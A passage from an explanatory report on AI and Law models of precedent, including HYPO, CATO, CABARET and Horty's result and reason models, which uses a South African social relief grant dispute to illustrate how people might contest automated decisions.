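# What computational models of legal precedent teach about contestable AI decisions

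## What does it mean to contest a decision by pointing to earlier ones?

A precedent is a decided case that someone cites as a guide or a constraint for a later one. Since the 1980s, researchers in a field called AI and Law have written computer programs and formal theories that reproduce lawyers' arguments from precedent and work out when a past ruling binds a later court. They had courts in mind, but public offices and companies now leave many decisions about people to software. Someone who loses out may want to object much as a litigant would, by pointing to a similar person who got a better decision.

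### A refused grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults who cannot support themselves, illustrates what such an objection involves. Judge Twala (2025) described the scheme in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Under regulations of April 2022, people could apply only online. The social security agency compared each applicant's means with government databases and bank records, and where the two disagreed, the bank check prevailed. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, though part of the fall was probably because the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month.

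The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court struck down several of the regulations, including those that authorised the automated checks (Wits University, *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, 2026). The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment (Damons, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, 2026).

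A hypothetical applicant has no earnings, but last month she borrowed R700 from a cousin. The income limit has by this time risen to R624, so the bank check registers a deposit above it and the system refuses her. She might dispute the facts, saying that the money never arrived or that the check counted it twice as it moved between accounts in her household. The two groups alleged both faults in court. Or she might accept the facts and say that the agency misapplied the rule, because a loan is not income. Much of the litigation was about this point. The scheme could treat any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for someone else. The groups asked the court to define income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments.

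She might also say that her neighbour, who has no earnings either and who also borrowed R700, got the grant.

The complaint about the neighbour is an argument from precedent. The applicant takes a decided case, claims that her own is the same in every respect that matters, and concludes that the outcome should be the same. Unlike the other two complaints, this one doesn't identify an error in the bank record or depend on a particular reading of the word "income". Its obvious weakness is that it shows the two decisions are inconsistent without showing which is wrong. The agency may have paid the neighbour by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* accepts that consistency gives some reason to treat earlier decisions as sources of law, but denies that consistency alone can justify repeating a wrong one. Lawyers also reserve the word "precedent"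 for a ruling by a court or tribunal on a disputed point of law. The neighbour's approval is not such a ruling, so the applicant's argument has to rest on equal treatment.

Whether any of these objections can get her the money depends on procedure. A decision process is contestable if an affected person can challenge a decision on stated grounds and have it changed when the challenge succeeds. An appeal alone is not enough. The grant had an appeal, but applicants could not submit new evidence, so a woman with a letter from her cousin had no way to prove that the deposit was a loan. Fasken's *Breaking Barriers* (2025) notes that the government's lawyers conceded the restriction in court and that the High Court required the agency to admit new evidence. A person can be heard without being able to win, and Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) points out that UK law on fully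 automated decisions now lists a right to contest alongside rights to information, to make representations and to human intervention.

### How earlier rulings bind courts

Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries follow the doctrine of *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided." An earlier ruling helps to make the law, so a later court must respect it even if the judges think it was wrong. Most people feel freer than that to reconsider their own past choices.

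Under the doctrine, a court must follow the decisions of the courts above it but not those of the courts below it. Federal trial judges in the United States, for example, must follow the court of appeals for their circuit, and the English Court of Appeal must follow the country's highest court. Most appeal courts must also follow their own earlier decisions. They can usually *overrule* one, depriving it of binding force, but generally only if they think it plainly wrong or if it meets a similarly demanding test.

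A ruling binds later courts only through the part of its facts and reasoning on which the outcome rests. Lawyers call this part the *ratio decidendi*; this report calls it the stated reason. Later courts may ignore the other remarks in the judgment, called *obiter dicta*. Judges rarely label the stated reason, so finding it takes some interpretation. In a famous case about a decomposing snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the court held the manufacturer liable to the woman who drank it. One could read the decision as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any article that may injure someone if its maker is careless.

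Even when the stated reason is clear and the new case falls within it, a court may still *distinguish* the precedent, that is, decline to follow it because of a difference that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the law of trusts. A trustee wrongly hands over property he holds for someone else, and a court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing for it, must give it back. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may rule that a recipient who has relied on the gift to her detriment can keep it. Formally, the new ruling must keep the old one's conditions and add to them, and it must still produce the old result on the old facts. The court also cannot rely on a fact that was already present in the first case, since that would imply that the first court had weighed the matter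 wrongly.

Any court can distinguish a precedent, even one it has no power to overrule, so it is puzzling how precedents constrain anybody. If a precedent simply laid down a rule, distinguishing would let lower courts keep rewriting the rules of higher ones, yet a rule is usually meant to settle a class of cases without reopening each of them. Some philosophers therefore argue that the principles behind a decision are what bind later courts. Others hold that a precedent settles how the reasons for each side balanced on its particular facts, and that later courts must treat that balance as correct. This view makes distinguishing much easier to explain, because a court that meets a new fact has a new balance to strike. The formal models of precedent are largely attempts to make such ideas exact.

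The agency could try the same move against the refused applicant by replying that her neighbour borrowed money once, while her cousin lends her R700 every month. That could be a good distinction, because regular support looks more like income than a single loan does. A difference in the day of the deposit would not be a good distinction. No two cases are identical, so nearly all of the argument is about which differences matter.

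In civil-law countries, precedent officially has a much smaller role. The orthodox French view is that the legislature makes the law and courts only apply it, and French judgments do not mention earlier cases. In practice, however, a vast body of decisions interprets the five fairly short articles of the civil code on which the French law of civil wrongs rests, and lawyers regularly cite those decisions to the courts. So an appeal to similar cases can carry weight in both traditions. But where past decisions do not formally bind, a judge who thinks an earlier one mistaken may simply say so and decide otherwise.

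### Explanation and justification

Suppose the applicant asks why she was refused, and the agency answers that the software found deposits of R700 and compared them with a limit of R624. This is an *explanation* of how the system computed its output. It may be complete and true, but it does not address her complaint that a loan should not count. To answer that, the agency would have to offer a *justification*, an argument that the refusal was right under the law. It might argue, for example, that "income" in the regulations covers borrowed money because of the purpose of the grant or because a court has already read the word that way.

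The gap is wider where software has learned its behaviour from examples. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "pay" and "refuse". Its developers fit it to training data, usually a large set of past cases with known outcomes. Its inputs are measurable properties of each case, called features, such as the number of deposits in a month. An engineer may be able to show that frequent deposits pushed a classifier towards refusal, but this does not establish whether the law permits anyone to hold frequent deposits against an applicant.

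Researchers in AI and Law have mostly studied how to justify legal decisions. Rissland, Ashley and Loui explain why in *AI and Law*, a survey of the field: however a reasoner reaches a legal answer, "it must be explained, justified, compared to and contrasted with alternatives". Similarly, an appeal court examines the reasons given in the lower court's judgment, not the judge's thought process.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave the field a template for arguments in 1958. *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, describes how he treated an argument as the justification of a claim that remains open to defeat, and divided it into six parts. In the grant case, the *claim* is that the agency should refuse the application, and the *data* are the R700 deposit. The *warrant* is the rule linking them, that deposits above the limit disqualify an applicant,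 and its *backing* is the regulation the rule comes from. A *qualifier* such as "presumably" marks how firmly the claim holds, and a *rebuttal* states an exception, such as that the money was a loan. The layout helps someone contest the decision by showing where the argument can fail. The applicant can argue that the exception covers her. The two campaigning groups challenged the backing and won in the High Court.

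Justification also has a limit, because an office could give a respectable legal argument for a refusal that its classifier had actually based on the applicant's postcode. Someone who suspects this kind of discrimination needs an explanation of how the classifier reached its decision as well as a legal justification for it.

### From rules to cases

The first attempts to put law into programs mostly used rules. TAXMAN, which the law professor L. Thorne McCarty presented to lawyers in the *Harvard Law Review* (McCarty (1977), in *Reflections on "Taxman"*), treated questions about the taxation of corporate reorganisations as theorems to prove. The best-known rule-based program came from Imperial College London, where Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated much of a 1981 statute into the programming language Prolog. One of their rules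 makes a person a citizen if she was born in the UK after the act took effect and a parent was then a citizen or settled there. They chose this act partly because it had no case law yet. They handled vague terms by assuming that the terms applied and stating the assumption in the answer, so the program would report that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". They said they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning, but the method suited welfare offices. A follow-up project coded about 90 per cent of the UK's supplementary benefit legislation in two months, although nobody evaluated the result. *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers* (Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2012) traces software that Oracle sells to governments back to this work.

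Rules of this kind can't help the grant applicant when the dispute is over what a word like "income" covers. McCarty's later work on TAXMAN dealt with the same word through *Eisner v Macomber*, a US Supreme Court case on whether a shareholder who receives extra shares as a dividend has taxable income. The majority reasoned that she held more shares but the same fraction of the company, so she was like someone whose shares had merely risen in value, whom everyone agreed the state should not tax. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, moved from a dividend in shares to one in bonds, then short-term notes, then cash, which everyone agreed was taxable, and argued that no step was large enough to justify drawing a line. McCarty represented both arguments as series of changes to a clear case, though the early version lacked a finished method for finding such a series. Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin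 Ashley developed reasoning from cases further in HYPO, a program that argues both sides of trade-secret disputes by citing and distinguishing precedents. They presented it in Boston in 1987, at the first International Conference on AI and Law, where a panel treated rule-based and case-based methods as competitors. Most researchers later came to see the methods as complementary, since a statute supplies the word and the cases show what it covers.

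## How do programs argue from past cases?

Earlier cases can show what a word like "income" covers only if someone can tell which cases are alike, and surface resemblance is a poor guide to that. *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon's retrospective on three decades of this research, gives some examples. In one famous line of rulings, courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car because all of them were dangerous without looking it. Researchers have likewise compared disputes about a fox, some wild ducks, a shoal of pilchards and a whale with a lawsuit about a baseball, because in each somebody was chasing the animal or ball.

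Raw facts can also make different cases look the same. A loan of R700 and a wage of R700 are identical in a bank record. Comparing cases by their legal conclusions doesn't help either, because the applicant and the agency disagree about whether the loan counts as income. A program therefore needs descriptions between raw facts and legal conclusions, close enough to the facts that a person can find them in a judgment, but general enough to cover both a coffee urn and a car.

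### HYPO and its dimensions

HYPO covers US trade-secret law, under which a company (the plaintiff) can sue a competitor (the defendant) for taking its confidential information. The plaintiff must show that it had valuable information and made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. It must also show that the defendant either used the information knowing it was confidential or got it by dubious means, such as bribery. Defendants typically answer that they could have got the information legitimately or that they developed it themselves.

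*Modelling Legal Argument*, a doctoral dissertation (Ashley 1988), gives the fullest early account of HYPO. The program reasons from a case base of 33 decided cases, two of them invented. Each is a structured record of facts such as the parties, their products and any agreements between them. From these facts HYPO determines which of 13 dimensions apply. A dimension is an aspect of a case whose values range from most favourable to one side to most favourable to the other. One dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed its secret, which can run from zero to ten million. The plaintiff's case gets weaker as this number rises.

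Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, describe a dimension as having three parts: prerequisites, which are facts that must hold before the dimension applies; one particular fact, such as the number of outsiders, that makes a case stronger or weaker; and the direction of change in that fact that helps each side. If a case meets only some of the prerequisites, the dimension is a "near miss", and HYPO saves it for hypothetical questions.

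Ten of the 13 dimensions amount to a yes or a no, as Bench-Capon and colleagues point out. For example, a former employee either brought the plaintiff's tools to the defendant or didn't. The other three vary by degree: disclosures to outsiders, the plaintiff's security measures, and the competitive advantage the defendant gained in time or money saved.

HYPO finds precedents for a new case by building a diagram called a claim lattice. The new case goes at the root, and every precedent that shares at least one dimension with it goes below. One precedent ranks above another only if it shares all the dimensions that the other shares with the new case and at least one more. In a dispute called *Structural Dynamics*, one precedent shared three dimensions with the new case and another shared two, but HYPO ranked neither above the other because the larger set did not include all of the smaller one.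 Ashley thought such precedents could not be meaningfully compared.

Most case-based programs of the time settled conflicts by giving each feature a fixed weight and choosing the best match. Ashley rejected this approach, arguing that a feature's importance depends on what else is in the case and that lawyers learn a great deal from seeing conflicting precedents set against each other. Statistics would not have worked well anyway, since Bench-Capon estimates that finding a reliable boundary between winning and losing cases would have taken hundreds or even thousands of them, each analysed by hand.

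### *USM v Marson* in three steps

In the 1950s the USM Corporation developed a machine for making blind rivets, fasteners that a worker can insert from one side of the material. Marson Fastener hired a USM employee to build a similar machine and gave him blueprints of USM's machine. USM had made its employees sign nondisclosure agreements and had kept the general public out of its production areas. But it had not told employees that the drawings were secret or stamped them "confidential", and it had let distributors, including Marson, take escorted tours. The main issue before the highest court of Massachusetts in 1979 was whether USM had done enough to protect its secret.

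HYPO finds that two dimensions apply, security measures and competitive advantage. *Space Aero v Darling*, which the plaintiff won in Maryland in 1965, is the only precedent in the case base, apart from USM's own case, that shares both. Five other cases share only security measures and six share only competitive advantage, so HYPO ranks *Space Aero* above all eleven.

The program argues in three steps. One side cites a precedent, the other side responds, and the first side rebuts the response. Lawyers follow much the same order at US Supreme Court hearings, although the judges there often interrupt.

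HYPO cites *Space Aero* to argue that USM should win because USM took security measures and Marson saved time or expense through its access to USM's information. Both things were also true in *Space Aero*, where the plaintiff won.

Marson can respond by distinguishing the precedent or by citing a counterexample, a case at least as close to the new one that went the other way. HYPO finds two distinctions. In *Space Aero* the defendant had paid the plaintiff's former employee to change jobs, and the employee had brought product-development information with him. Both facts helped the plaintiff, and HYPO's record of USM's case has neither, so USM's case is weaker in these respects. A third difference makes USM's case stronger than the precedent, so Marson cannot use it. The plaintiff in *Space Aero* won even though it had disclosed its secret to the defendant during negotiations, and USM had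 made no such disclosure.

HYPO's rebuttals respond to counterexamples. The program finds no counterexample to *Space Aero*, so it prints "None" under USM's rebuttal. A lawyer for USM could still have pointed out that USM, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, disclosed nothing in negotiations. Bench-Capon lists emphasising a strength like this among the possible rebuttals.

All three steps appear when USM relies on *Eastern Marble*, a 1977 Massachusetts case in which the plaintiff had taken security measures and won:

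- **USM cites the case.** It took security measures, as the plaintiff in *Eastern Marble* did, so it should win too.
- **Marson responds.** The plaintiff and defendant in *Eastern Marble* had a nondisclosure agreement, and USM and Marson had none. Marson also offers a counterexample, *Healy v Murphy*, in which the plaintiff had taken some security measures and lost.
- **USM rebuts.** It took more security measures than the plaintiff in *Healy*, and Marson saved more time or expense than the defendant there.

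HYPO rates USM's argument as stronger because only USM can cite cases that the other side cannot answer with a closer counterexample. The court also ruled for USM, saying that the owner of a trade secret need not take "heroic measures". It relied on *Space Aero* and *Eastern Marble*, and it distinguished *Healy* by the lack of precautions in that case, much as HYPO does. Of the nine precedents that HYPO selected as USM's best, the court cited seven in USM's favour. It could not have cited the other two, because one dates from 1984, after the ruling, and the other is fictitious.

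This is a good match, but Ashley was evaluating his own program on a case base he had assembled for it, and the court also discussed 31 cases that were not in the case base. In another of his comparisons, HYPO and the court disagreed. Lindley, an Amoco employee, had developed a computer program for analysing oil-well data on his own time, and Amoco sued to stop him using it elsewhere. HYPO rated Amoco's argument as stronger, but the Supreme Court of Oklahoma ruled for Lindley. HYPO had found the distinction that the court relied on, which was that Lindley's nondisclosure agreement did not specifically cover the program, but the court gave it more weight. HYPO can list the differences between two cases but cannot judge how much each one matters.

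### Asking what would change the argument

HYPO is named for its use of hypothetical cases. Ashley and Rissland illustrate the program with a dispute between Crown Industries, which made hydraulic power packs for automatic doors, and its competitor Kawneer. Crown had disclosed its secret to seven outsiders. On Kawneer's behalf, HYPO cites *Midland-Ross*, in which the plaintiff had also made disclosures and lost. Crown responds that the *Midland-Ross* plaintiff had told 100 outsiders, and that the plaintiff in *Data General* won despite telling 6,000. Kawneer replies that those 6,000 were obliged to keep the information confidential.

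HYPO next generates a hypothetical in which Crown's seven outsiders had also promised to keep quiet. *Data General* would then share two dimensions with Crown's case while *Midland-Ross* still shared one, so the closest precedent would favor Crown. Crown's lawyer therefore learns that she should find out what those seven people agreed to. The program produces the hypothetical by looking for near misses, which are dimensions that would apply if one fact were added.

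The program can also vary a case by pushing one dimension to an extreme, or by combining the features that favour the plaintiff in one precedent with those that favour the defendant in another. Judges do something similar when they test how far a lawyer will take an argument. In the grant example, a program of this kind might show the refused applicant that a signed repayment agreement would bring her case closer to her neighbour's.

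### CATO and its factors

After moving to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989, Ashley developed CATO with his student Vincent Aleven. The program taught law students to argue from cases, and in particular to distinguish them. In *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, Aleven describes how students could ask CATO for sample arguments, which it generated on the spot, and then write their own.

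CATO covers the same area of law as HYPO and has a larger case base, with 148 cases, but it uses factors instead of dimensions. A factor is a recurring pattern of facts that is either present or absent in a case and always favours the same side. CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side, numbered F1 to F27 with no F9.

| Subject | Factors that favour the plaintiff | Factors that favour the defendant |
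|---|---|---|
| Agreements and confidence | F4 defendant agreed not to disclose; F13 noncompetition agreement; F21 defendant knew the information was confidential | F1 plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations; F5 agreement not specific; F23 plaintiff waived confidentiality |
| Keeping the secret | F6 security measures; F12 disclosures to outsiders were restricted | F10 secrets disclosed to outsiders; F19 no security measures; F27 disclosure in a public forum |
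| How the defendant got the information | F2 bribed an employee; F7 employee brought tools; F14 used restricted materials; F22 invasive techniques; F26 deception | F3 employee was the sole developer; F17 generated it independently; F25 reverse-engineered the product |
| The information and the products | F8 competitive advantage; F15 unique product; F18 identical products | F11 knowledge about customers' business; F16 product could be reverse-engineered; F20 competitors knew it; F24 obtainable elsewhere |

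Once each case is a list of factors, a program can sort the differences between two cases by which side they help. Suppose a plaintiff cites a precedent that an earlier plaintiff won. *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications* (Prakken, 2025) describes two kinds of difference that the defendant can use to distinguish the precedent. The precedent may have had factors favoring the plaintiff that the new case lacks, or the new case may have factors favoring the defendant that the precedent lacked. The defendant can't use an extra factor favoring the plaintiff in the new case, or the absence of one that favored the defendant in the precedent, because these differences make the new case stronger than the one a plaintiff has already won.

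### Playing a difference down or up

A distinction that passes this test may still be weak. Aleven (2003) argued in *Using background knowledge in case-based legal reasoning* that earlier models left out the general legal knowledge lawyers use to judge whether a difference is significant. CATO represents this knowledge with intermediate factors, which are legal concepts between the basic factors and the outcome, such as whether the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy. CATO arranges them in five hierarchies, one for each legal issue. The factors below an intermediate factor are reasons for thinking it is present or absent.

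In an invented example, the plaintiff won the precedent case, in which the defendant had agreed not to disclose the information (F4) and the product was unique (F15). In the new case, the product is also unique, but the defendant made no such agreement. The new plaintiff took security measures (F6), which the earlier plaintiff had not.

The defendant distinguishes the precedent because F4 is missing from the current case. He plays up the difference by describing it more generally, arguing that the earlier plaintiff tried to keep the information secret by getting a promise, while this one made no effort. The plaintiff plays it down at the same level of generality, arguing that locks and visitor controls (F6) are also efforts to maintain secrecy, so the two cases are alike in the respect that matters. This way of downplaying a distinction is called substitution, because F6 takes the place of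 F4.

The defendant can reasonably reply that security measures bear on fewer issues than a promise not to disclose. In a version of CATO's hierarchies that Bench-Capon tabulates, such a promise bears on whether the plaintiff kept the information secret and whether the two sides had a confidential relationship, while security measures bear only on secrecy. A locked door may show that the plaintiff cared about its secret, but it doesn't put the defendant under a duty of confidence. To establish that duty, the plaintiff would need something else, perhaps evidence that the defendant knew the information was confidential (F21).

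In a variant of the example, the defendant did promise not to disclose, but the plaintiff had revealed some of the information during negotiations (F1). The distinction here is a new factor in the defendant's favour. The plaintiff can try to downplay it by cancellation, arguing that her security measures make up for the disclosure and that, overall, she still tried to keep the information secret.

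One factor can also cancel another within the precedent. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe a precedent with a noncompetition agreement (F13) that the new case lacks. If the precedent also contained an agreement that was not specific (F5), the plaintiff can say that the missing factor added little. The hierarchies would allow more arguments of this sort than CATO offers. According to *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997), CATO blocks interpretations that other factors in the case strongly contradict.

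CATO can draw analogies to past cases, distinguish them, and play distinctions up or down. It can also cite a favourable case to emphasise a strength or to show that a weakness is not fatal, and it can answer the other side's precedent with a counterexample that is as close to the current case, or closer. Later researchers have used this list of moves more or less unchanged.

In the grant dispute, the agency can play up the cousin's monthly loans by calling them regular support, and the applicant can play them down by calling them debts she has to repay. Both descriptions are true, and CATO's method would generate both if its hierarchy included both. But a person has to write the hierarchy, and if that person put loans from relatives only under "support", the program could not construct the applicant's reply.

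### When the rules run out

HYPO and CATO deal with law that grew largely out of court decisions. Rissland and David Skalak designed CABARET for disputes that start from written rules, like the one about the grant, and applied it to the US income-tax deduction for home offices. One component of CABARET reasons with rules, another reasons with cases, and a third passes tasks between them. When the rules use a term that they do not define, the program turns to precedents about that term. Dividing the work this way also keeps the argument relevant, because the program can ignore any difference between two cases that concerns an undisputed term.

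Even when a rule is clear, cases can support it or undermine it. CABARET chooses a strategy based on whether the facts meet the rule's conditions and whether the arguer wants the rule to apply. Suppose the rule gives the grant to anyone whose deposits are below the limit, and the applicant's are above it. She wants the grant anyway, so she has to *broaden* the rule. She needs a precedent like the case of her neighbour, whom the agency paid despite a deposit over the limit. She can then argue that the agency need not insist on the condition now because it did not insist on it before. The agency wants to *confirm the miss*, so it would cite people with similar deposits whom it refused.

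If the deposits were below the limit, the applicant and the agency would swap positions. The applicant would only have to *confirm the hit* by citing others who met the condition and received the grant. The agency would have to *discredit* the rule, perhaps by citing someone who met the condition but whom it rightly refused.

After choosing a strategy, CABARET uses the outcomes of the available precedents to decide whether to draw an analogy with them or distinguish them. Rissland and Skalak also catalogued less respectable forms of legal argument, such as the straw man and the make-weight, but the program produces only straightforward comparisons with a precedent.

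### The analyst's hidden choice

Factors are much easier to work with than dimensions, and most later research adopted them, including the formal theories of when a precedent binds. However, they lose detail, most visibly about disclosures to outsiders. HYPO records how many outsiders the plaintiff told, and the two sides can argue about whether seven is more like 100 or more like none. In CATO, factor F10 is present if the plaintiff told any outsider. Similarly, F6 covers every level of security above the minimum. At some point along each range, the facts stop helping one side and start helping the other. In CATO, the person who turns the judgment into a list of factors fixes that point in advance, so, as Bench-Capon observes, the two sides can no longer argue about where it lies.

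The argument in *USM v Marson* was almost entirely about whether USM had taken sufficient precautions. Everyone accepted that it had taken some. An analyst who gives the case factor F6, "security measures", has in effect decided the question in USM's favour before the program starts. Choosing F19, "no security measures", decides it in Marson's favour, and rather unfairly. CATO has no factor for a company that took some precautions but too few.

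HYPO has some of the same trouble, even with its dimensions. Bench-Capon and colleagues note that Ashley and Rissland first thought of dimensions as neutral, with each end favouring a different side, but that during the project Ashley came to sort them into those that generally help the plaintiff, such as security measures, and those that generally help the defendant.

HYPO's output for *USM* shows this effect. When asked to cite *Healy* on Marson's behalf, the program leaves the heading for facts that support Marson empty and prints only that the defendant in *Healy* won "even though" the plaintiff had adopted security measures. Marson's obvious argument is that USM, like the plaintiff in *Healy*, did too little. HYPO cannot make this argument because it can never count security measures as a reason for the defendant.

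Some factors are also vague. F16 is present if someone could reverse-engineer the product, working out the secret by examining it. That might take a glance or many years of expert work, and with enough effort someone could probably reverse-engineer almost anything. The *Restatement of Torts*, an authoritative summary of the US law, uses the "ease or difficulty" of acquiring the information instead of a yes-or-no test.

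The parties in *Pierson v Post*, an American case about a hunted fox, disputed how close a hunter must come to catching an animal before he owns it. The Roman emperor Justinian required physical possession, while other authorities accepted a mortal wound or certain capture. An analyst who wants a factor called "caught" must first choose between these views, and that choice largely decides the case.

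This matters a good deal if an office uses a list of factors to decide whether to pay someone, though not much in CATO's classroom, where students are learning what to do with factors they already have. Suppose the list contains "receives regular support from relatives", and an official or a program has marked this factor as present because the applicant's cousin lent her money in two successive months. She could cite and distinguish precedents skilfully and still lose, because her objection is that two loans are not regular support. To raise that objection, she would have to see which factors the office had assigned to her case and be able to dispute them.

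Going back to dimensions would only partly solve this. Bench-Capon reports that some later programs let a factor favour a side more or less strongly, but that an analyst still describes each case before the program runs, and nobody can challenge that description within the program. Prakken reports that Ashley and his students have been experimenting since 2023 with language models that supply the factors. This saves the analyst time, but a model can assign the wrong factor, just as a person can, and the applicant would need the same opportunity to dispute it.

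## When does a past case force the outcome of a new one?

HYPO and CATO generate arguments for both sides and leave a person to decide between them. This is what an advocate or a law student needs, but someone contesting a decision may want to prove that the past decisions of the court or office require it to rule in her favor. Formal theories of precedent are attempts to define exactly when past decisions force an outcome.

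### Three accounts of what a precedent does

In 1989 Larry Alexander, an American law professor, distinguished three ways of understanding precedent. To see how they differ, imagine that an appeal tribunal has ruled on a case like the neighbour's. A man with no earnings borrowed R700, the deposit took him over the income limit, and the tribunal awarded him the grant.

Under the *natural model*, as Bench-Capon summarises the scheme, the next tribunal tries to reach the correct decision and may consider the earlier ruling among other things. It might matter, for example, that people have since borrowed money believing that a loan was safe. Under the *rule model*, the ruling contains a rule such as "a loan is not income", and later tribunals must apply it wherever it fits. They cannot narrow the rule or distinguish the earlier case. Under the *result model*, the ruling controls only later cases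 that are at least as strong for the applicant as the man's case was.

Alexander favoured the rule model and raised objections to the result model. The phrase "at least as strong" is an obvious difficulty, because any two cases differ in many respects, and a tribunal that had to weigh all the differences itself would be using the natural model again. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, defended the result model in 2004. He drew on HYPO, CATO and a 1998 paper by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor for his measure of strength.

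### A case as two rules and a priority

Prakken and Sartor wanted to use precedents in a formal dialogue between two parties, and for this purpose they turned each case into rules. Suppose an analyst describes grant cases with four factors, two that favour the applicant (p) and two that favour the agency (d):

- **p1:** the applicant has to repay the money.
- **p2:** the applicant has no earnings.
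- **d1:** the applicant's deposits exceed the income limit.
- **d2:** the same relative sends money every month.

The imaginary precedent has p1, p2 and d1. All the factors on one side together form the case's strongest reason for that side, so the case yields the rules "if p1 and p2, pay" and "if d1, refuse". Both rules apply to the man and they conflict, so at least one must have exceptions. The tribunal paid him, so the rule for paying takes priority over the rule for refusing. In the same way, a whole case base becomes a set of rules for each side and an incomplete list of priorities between them.

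The translation assumes that an extra factor for a side can only strengthen that side, which is not always true. Prakken and Sartor themselves pointed out that rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, while the two together may be a reason to go. Bench-Capon thinks that CATO's factors do not have this problem, and that an analyst can exclude factors that do.

It is harder to decide a new case that lacks one of the winner's factors. An applicant who earns a little from a market stall does not have p2, so the rule "if p1 and p2, pay" doesn't cover her. Prakken and Sartor let a party *broaden* the rule by dropping p2 while keeping its priority over the rule for refusing. Bench-Capon objects that nothing justifies this step unless a judge endorses it. The facts and outcome of the past case alone don't show whether the loan would have been enough if the earlier applicant had had some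 earnings.

### The result model

Horty's result model takes the cautious course and does not broaden. Van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis from Utrecht, states it compactly. Write the facts of a case as a pair (X, Y), where X is the set of factors that favour one side and Y is the set that favour the other. If a court decided (X, Y) for the side that X favours, then a court must also decide (X′, Y′) for that side whenever

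X ⊆ X′ and Y′ ⊆ Y.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. So the new case must have every factor that helped the winner of the old case, and any factor it has against that side must also have been in the old case. This is the a fortiori argument in set notation. It needs no weights because it involves no direct comparison of two factors and relies only on the earlier court's judgment that X outweighed Y.

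Van Woerkom illustrates the model with bail. Strong community ties and a history of appearing for trial favour bail, while a risk of reoffending counts against it. Suppose a judge has granted bail to someone with strong community ties, no history of appearing and no risk of reoffending. The judge must then also grant it to a defendant who differs only in having a history of appearing.

In a second, invented ruling, the judge refused bail to someone who had ties and posed a risk but had no history of appearing. The three factors allow eight combinations, and the two rulings settle the outcome for four of them.

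| Community ties | History of appearing | Risk of reoffending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Must grant |
| Yes | No | No | Granted (precedent) |
| No | Yes | No | Open |
| No | No | No | Open |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refused (precedent) |
| No | Yes | Yes | Open |
| No | No | Yes | Must refuse |

In the third row, the precedents don't require bail, even though the defendant has always appeared for trial and nothing counts against him. The only defendant granted bail so far had community ties, and no judge has ruled on whether a record of appearing is enough without them. The model therefore leaves the judge free to decide either way. It is meant to hold a decision-maker to the way she or her predecessors have already weighed reasons, not to weigh them itself.

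Decision-makers often lack some of the facts, so Van Woerkom extends the original model to allow for factors whose presence is unknown. A new case falls under a precedent only if the known facts are enough to show that it is as strong as the precedent. If nobody knows whether a defendant poses a risk, a precedent in which the court found no risk does not help him. Facts missing from the precedent itself, however, do not limit its force. If a judge granted bail to someone with community ties without knowing whether he posed a risk, later judges must grant it to people with such ties even when they know of a risk, because the model assumes the known facts were enough for the decision. A court would probably want to resist such a generous reading of a ruling made without all the facts.

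### The reason model

The result model uses only the facts and the outcome of a judgment. Suppose the tribunal explained that it was awarding the man his grant because he had to repay the money. A lawyer would conclude that his lack of earnings didn't matter. Under the result model, every later applicant who relies on his case must still lack earnings.

In 2011 Horty introduced the reason model, which builds on work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond and gives the court's explanation a role. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out its definitions. A case now has three parts: its facts, its outcome and its stated reason R, which is a set of factors that favour the winner and were all present. The case creates a priority ordering among reasons. A reason V for the winning side outranks a reason U for the losing side if

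R ⊆ V and U ⊆ L,

where L is the set of all the loser's factors in the case. In other words, the stated reason beat everything that the losing side had. It therefore also beats any part of what the losing side had, and any larger reason that includes it beats the same things.

A later court may decide a case either way, for any reason, as long as its decision does not contradict this ordering. A contradiction arises when two reasons each outrank the other. The precedents force an outcome when every reason the court could give for the opposite outcome would produce a contradiction.

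In the grant precedent, the man had {p1, p2} against {d1} and won on the reason {p1}, so {p1} outranks {d1}. Now the applicant with the market stall appeals. She has to repay her loan but has some earnings, so her case is {p1} against {d1}. The tribunal could refuse her only because her deposits are above the limit, {d1}. That would rank {d1} above {p1}, contradicting the precedent, so the tribunal must pay her. The result model leaves her case open because she lacks p2.

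A third applicant also has a stall and a loan to repay, but her cousin lends her money every month. Her case is {p1} against {d1, d2}. The tribunal may distinguish the precedent and refuse her on the reason {d2}, or on {d1, d2} together. If it refuses her on {d2}, the ordering puts {d2} above {p1} and {p1} above {d1}, which is consistent. The tribunal may not refuse her on {d1} alone, because the man won even though his deposits also exceeded the limit. Lawyers already place the same limit on distinguishing.

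The tribunal can also follow the precedent and pay her. If it does so for reason {p1}, it ranks {p1} above {d1, d2}, and the agency can no longer use monthly lending to distinguish cases of this kind.

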